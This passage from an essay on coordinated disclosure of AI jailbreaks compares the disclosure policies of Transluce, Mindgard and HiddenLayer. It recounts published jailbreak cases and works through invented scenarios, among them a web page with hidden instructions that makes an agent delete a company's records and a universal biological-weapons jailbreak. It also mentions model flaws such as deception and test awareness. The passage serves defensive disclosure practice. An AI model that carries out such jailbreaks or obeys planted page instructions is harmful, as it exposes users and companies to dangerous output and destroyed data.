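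The new institution would be a clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check the identity of anyone who submits one, test the claim against a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also set an embargo that gives developers a reasonable period for repairs. Afterwards, it would pay the finder a bounty funded by the developers and help the finder publish. It would publish statistics for each model, including how many jailbreaks people had found and how long the repairs took.

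These functions would address most of the problems lone testers face. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI, for instance, would have had a dated record, an outside assessment and a deadline. A common embargo would also let a tester warn every developer without settling separate terms with each.

Identity checks would deter some testers who value anonymity, though, and a body that holds working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an attractive target for thieves. Its independence would also need protection if the developers it grades pay for its bounties. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks himself, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments, so both know the reporting channels first-hand but would also benefit from better ones.

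CERT/CC could take on part of this role, since FLARE-AI already sends reports into its coordination process. CERT/CC also has decades of experience with companies that are slow to respond. It would still need people who can judge whether an answer about a pathogen is accurate and dangerous, and a rule for deciding when a partial fix is good enough to end an embargo. For jailbreaks that work on open-weight models, it would have to set a disclosure date knowing that some copies will stay vulnerable.

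## How much detail to publish, and when

A tester who has reported a finding still has to decide how much to publish and when. These are two decisions, though people often argue about them as one. *No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) describes a dilemma in which publishing test results holds developers to account but may also give attackers a blueprint. The dilemma is less stark if the tester chooses the level of detail separately from the date. For example, the tester who emailed the office assistant could publish the checklist question the same day, describe the technique once the deployer has restricted the assistant's tools, and release the exact email a year later or never.

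### Transluce's two kinds of finding

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has committed in advance to rules on how much detail to publish and when. It designed its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find in independent evaluations. Developers then know the terms before testing starts, and evaluators can't quietly extend a deadline to please a client. But Transluce summarises the requirement as having a policy and following it. If that is all it requires, an evaluator could presumably comply whether its policy was to publish after 30 days or after a year.

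Transluce divides its findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would give them meaningful uplift.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Traditional software flaws generally qualify. A small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards also qualify, including universal jailbreaks and weaknesses that let users get dangerous help with biology or cyberattacks.

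Transluce mostly studies behavioural flaws, such as flattery, deception, hate speech and a model's awareness that someone is testing it. Secrecy is often less useful for these flaws. A chatbot that flatters people in a mental health crisis can hurt them without any attacker, and people who knew about the flaw could protect themselves by switching to another product. Transluce therefore decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public.

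The idea that AI needs its own procedure is older than this policy. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) contrasted the established process for software vulnerabilities with the largely ad hoc reporting of algorithmic flaws, and proposed a structured process for reporting those flaws. Transluce's approach to behavioural flaws still leaves a lot to judgement, so a developer can't tell from the policy whether it will get any warning about a particular flaw.

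The condition about fixes is also awkward for open-weight models. Nobody can fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a universal jailbreak that works on them easily meets the condition about harm but may fail the one about fixes. On a strict reading, the general promise of advance notice wouldn't cover one of the most dangerous kinds of finding. Transluce probably doesn't intend that reading, since it names universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability.

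### Sixty days, and some strings held back

For security vulnerabilities, Transluce generally notifies the developer before the public. If the system is publicly available, it generally publishes within 60 days of notifying the developer, though the two can agree on a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could share the flaw, and the platforms that host those systems. The confidentiality terms of some bounties would forbid such warnings.

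Sixty days is long enough to retrain a classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but often too short to replace a model. A developer that needs a new model would have to protect users with a classifier in the meantime or negotiate an extension.

Transluce tries to give developers specific, reproducible examples, but it may hold back a subset of the attack strings to check the repair. A developer given all 100 of an evaluator's strings for one technique could pass every retest by blocking those exact strings. If the evaluator holds back 20 chosen at random, the developer has to block the technique itself to be sure of passing. If none of the 20 works after the repair, similar strings probably succeed less than about 15% of the time (3/20, at 95% confidence).

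Withholding 60 strings would lower that limit to 5% and leave the developer with 40 examples. That should be plenty, because Peng and colleagues successfully retrained a filter from one real example of each technique. But the reserve gets used up, because once the evaluator sends a string to a hosted model, the developer can find it in stored conversations and train on it before the next test.

### When the usual rules don't apply

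Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make a biological weapon. It singles out open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch, because publication may help attackers without letting defenders fix anything. It may also share more with the developer than with the public.

Transluce may also publish without warning the developer if the developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to treat testers decently, but it can hurt users, because the developer gets no chance to protect them before publication. Publishing without warning seems easiest to justify when contacting the developer would put the tester at legal risk.

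Contracts can also override the policy. When a developer gives Transluce privileged access, a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following its usual practice, in which case Transluce promises to try in good faith to follow the spirit of the policy. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) distinguishes evaluations by the developer, by researchers it has contracted and by researchers with no contract, with grey areas in between, and an evaluator can move along this range from one project to the next. Readers of an evaluation therefore need to know which terms applied to it. The policy's remaining exception lets Transluce remove sensitive personal information.

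### Deadlines at other organisations

The AI security companies HiddenLayer and Mindgard have set different limits. The table assumes that a tester reports a flaw on 1 October and never gets a reply, and that HiddenLayer counts its 45 days from the first report.

| Organisation | Rule | Publication date |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | Treats a vendor as non-responsive after 15 days and publishes after 45 | 15 November |
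| Transluce | Has a general limit of 60 days and no separate rule for silence | By 30 November |
| Mindgard | Gives 90 days in one clause and 30 in another | 30 December or 31 October |

Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a 90-day deadline after the company's first attempts at private disclosure, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that it will publish details 30 days after the initial report. The shorter period may be meant for developers that don't answer, since Mindgard treats a developer as non-responsive after at least three attempts over 30 days or more. But the clause doesn't state this, so a developer that relied on the 90 days could find the details published earlier than it expected.

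Mindgard is clearer about what counts as a repair. It accepts filters, better instructions to the model, and changes to the system's design or the model itself. It may consider a repair incomplete if someone can easily get past it by varying the prompt. A developer that needs time for retraining has a better case for an extension if it protects users in the meantime. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, Mindgard may publish limited defensive guidance before day 30.

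Microsoft researchers found a weakness in the detection of AI-redesigned protein sequences. They worked with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to distribute patches, and delayed publication until these were widely adopted. The delay worked because identifiable companies could install the patches. The same rule could keep a finding about open-weight models secret forever.

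### What people have chosen to publish

Researchers have long published jailbreaks that nobody had fully fixed. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They defended full disclosure by arguing that the method was straightforward and that any dedicated team could have discovered it. Anthropic did much the same in 2024 with many-shot jailbreaking, which exploits a model's ability to read very long inputs. The company told competitors and academics in confidence, began to protect its own systems, and then published the technique so that others would work on the problem.

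In June 2026, Willison was still wondering whether Anthropic had successfully addressed the class of attacks in the 2023 paper, although he thought the company's newer classifiers were relevant. If Zou and colleagues had withheld the paper until there was a complete fix, they might have waited three years or more. Attackers could have found the method themselves in that time, and other researchers would have had no paper to learn from.

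0DIN's *Public Disclosures* describes each technique in a few sentences and gives a severity rating and a maximum score, but leaves out the full prompt. In one set of ten, every jailbreak has a low severity rating, but half have a maximum score of 100. Readers can't tell from the summaries why such effective attacks rate so low. Some summaries describe the framing closely enough that a skilled attacker could probably write a new version, so leaving out the prompt mainly slows down less skilled attackers.

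Subscribers to 0DIN's threat feed can get the complete prompts and signatures for detecting them, according to CyberSecTools' *0DIN Multi-Model Guardrail Jailbreak "Correct Me"*. Companies that need test material can get it this way. But a subscription fee on its own does little to keep out people who would misuse the prompts, and it excludes researchers who can't pay.

Some people publish because their private reports had no effect. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), citing a report in Time, says the anonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator began sharing techniques publicly after several companies ignored private warnings. Pliny also runs an online community of more than 20,000 people who develop jailbreaks together, and has worked with OpenAI on its safeguards. Less than 48 hours after Fable 5 was released, Pliny announced a jailbreak on X and named the kinds of technique involved.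 This appears to be the claim that Anthropic dismissed as not a real jailbreak. Naming the techniques gave other attackers some ideas, but outsiders couldn't settle the dispute without evidence of how harmful the answers were.

Mindgard showed a jailbreak prompt to a journalist at Axios instead, so Axios' readers didn't have to rely only on Mindgard's description. The prompt made ChatGPT generate graphic sexual and violent images, and Mindgard then found that it also worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the prompt was simple and never explicitly asked for such content.

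### Five questions before publishing

These cases suggest five questions for a tester to answer:

1. **Can anyone fix it?** If so, the tester should tell them first and agree on a date. If not, there is no repair to wait for, and a delay needs some other purpose.
2. **How broad is it?** A flaw in one product needs one private report. If it affects many products, the tester has to warn several developers at once, and a leak becomes more likely.
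3. **Is it already public, or would others easily find it?** Withholding something that attackers already have mostly keeps it from defenders.
4. **Who needs the exact text?** The people repairing the flaw usually do, and so does whoever checks the repair. Customers usually need to know only what to change.
5. **Will silence leave users exposed to a danger they could avoid?** If they could protect themselves by changing a setting or product, they need a warning even if the developer hasn't finished.

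A flaw may be so broad that publishing the technique is dangerous, even though thousands of users need to know that something is wrong. A sensible default is to publish only as much detail as people need to act. Testers can add more later, but they can't take back an attack string once people have copied it.

Three invented findings show how the questions work in practice.

A tester finds a string that makes a hosted chatbot explain how to open one brand of bicycle lock. The string doesn't work on other subjects or other companies' models, and online videos already show how to open the lock.

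The developer can fix this, so the tester reports the full string and proposes publication in 60 days. Keeping quiet until then adds almost no risk for users. After the fix, the tester can publish everything, because attackers gain little and other developers get a useful regression test. The tester can also publish everything if the developer never replies, because waiting indefinitely would prevent little harm.

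A tester finds a design fault in a software framework that three hundred companies have used to build AI agents. The framework lets an agent delete files while it is reading a web page, so instructions hidden in the page could make it destroy a company's records. The maintainers can repair the fault, but each company has to install the update. Each company can turn off file deletion until it does.

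The maintainers need a full demonstration, but the companies need only the affected versions, an explanation of the structural weakness and the setting to change. They can check the repair without the tester's web page by logging in with the agent's account and trying to delete a harmless file. The tester could give the maintainers 30 days to prepare an update, then publish an advisory without the attack text. If there are signs that attackers already know about the fault, the tester should publish the advisory at once, because the setting protects companies even without the update.

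How long to hold back the demonstration depends on how quickly companies install the update. If a fifth of the companies still exposed install it each week, the share exposed after t weeks is 0.8ᵗ, or about 123 of the 300 companies after four weeks and 21 after twelve. Releasing the demonstration at twelve weeks instead of four would give about 100 more companies time to update before a ready-made attack is public. The last few may never update, so the tester shouldn't wait for all 300.

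A tester spends months finding a universal technique that gets detailed answers about biological weapons from three hosted chatbots and two open-weight models. Nothing like it is public.

If a universal jailbreak works on both hosted chatbots and open-weight models, the tester should immediately give the technique and working examples to the developers of both and to a suitable government testing body. The hosted chatbots' developers can train classifiers against it, and the open-weight models' developers can improve their next release. Once the hosted chatbots are fixed, or at the agreed deadline, the tester can announce that the jailbreak exists, name the affected models and advise companies that run the open-weight ones to put a filter in front of them. The announcement should leave out the technique and any dangerous answers.

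Withholding the technique does little to protect the open-weight models from capable attackers, who can remove the refusals from their own copies anyway. Secrecy mainly stops novices from using the technique on those models and stops attackers from adapting it to get past the hosted models' new classifiers. But it also leaves companies that run the open-weight models without examples to train a filter on. The tester could give examples to organisations that make filters, which could then distribute the filters without the attack itself.

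The tester can't rely on a repair to determine when to release the technique, so they need to set a review date. At six months, for example, they could check whether someone else has published it and whether the hosted classifiers now stop reworded versions. If the technique is already circulating, continuing to withhold it would mostly hold back researchers and small deployers.

### If outsiders can't repeat the attack

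Withholding detail prevents other researchers from replicating a result. They can't check whether the tester ran an attack often enough, chose the most dramatic answers to report or mistook a harmless reply for a dangerous one. They also can't use the attack to compare defences, which was one of the main benefits of public lists.

Restricted access solves part of this problem. The tester, or an institution that holds the material, could give the strings to researchers who agree not to pass them on but remain free to publish their conclusions, including critical ones. Someone still has to decide who counts as a researcher. Researchers at well-known universities will qualify more easily than independent testers, many of whom are very good at finding jailbreaks.

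Releasing the strings later would let everyone check them, but the developer may have withdrawn the hosted model by then. The tester therefore needs to record the model version, the date, the settings, and every attempt, including the failures. On the day of the report, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact text. When the text comes out, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the same string existed on that date, though not that it worked.

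### If the developer dismisses the report

A report without details is easy to play down. In a reply included in CERT/CC's advisory about a flaw in DeepSeek's model, the company called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. DeepSeek may have been right about the category, but a jailbreak can still be serious. Readers who see only a general description and a denial have little basis for deciding between them.

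Evaluators have less reason to be vague with the developer than with the public, because a private report can include every detail of the attack. Even if they keep some attack strings for testing, they should give the developer enough working examples to reproduce the problem.

To convince the public, a tester needs someone independent to verify the claim. A journalist who reads a prompt, as Axios did, can confirm that it is simple and doesn't openly ask for forbidden content. A testing organisation can do more by running the prompt many times on a recorded version of the model, having a specialist judge the answers, and publishing the attack success rate without the prompt. For a claim about pathogens, the specialist must be a biologist, because a confident answer can be wrong in ways that make it useless to an attacker.

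Lee proposes a central body that would receive detailed results and records of the developer's repairs, and compare how much uplift different models give. The body could tell the public whether a repair had worked, without releasing the attack. It would need permission to publish that judgement even if the developer objected. Otherwise, a developer could silence the body as easily as it can silence a tester bound by a non-disclosure agreement.
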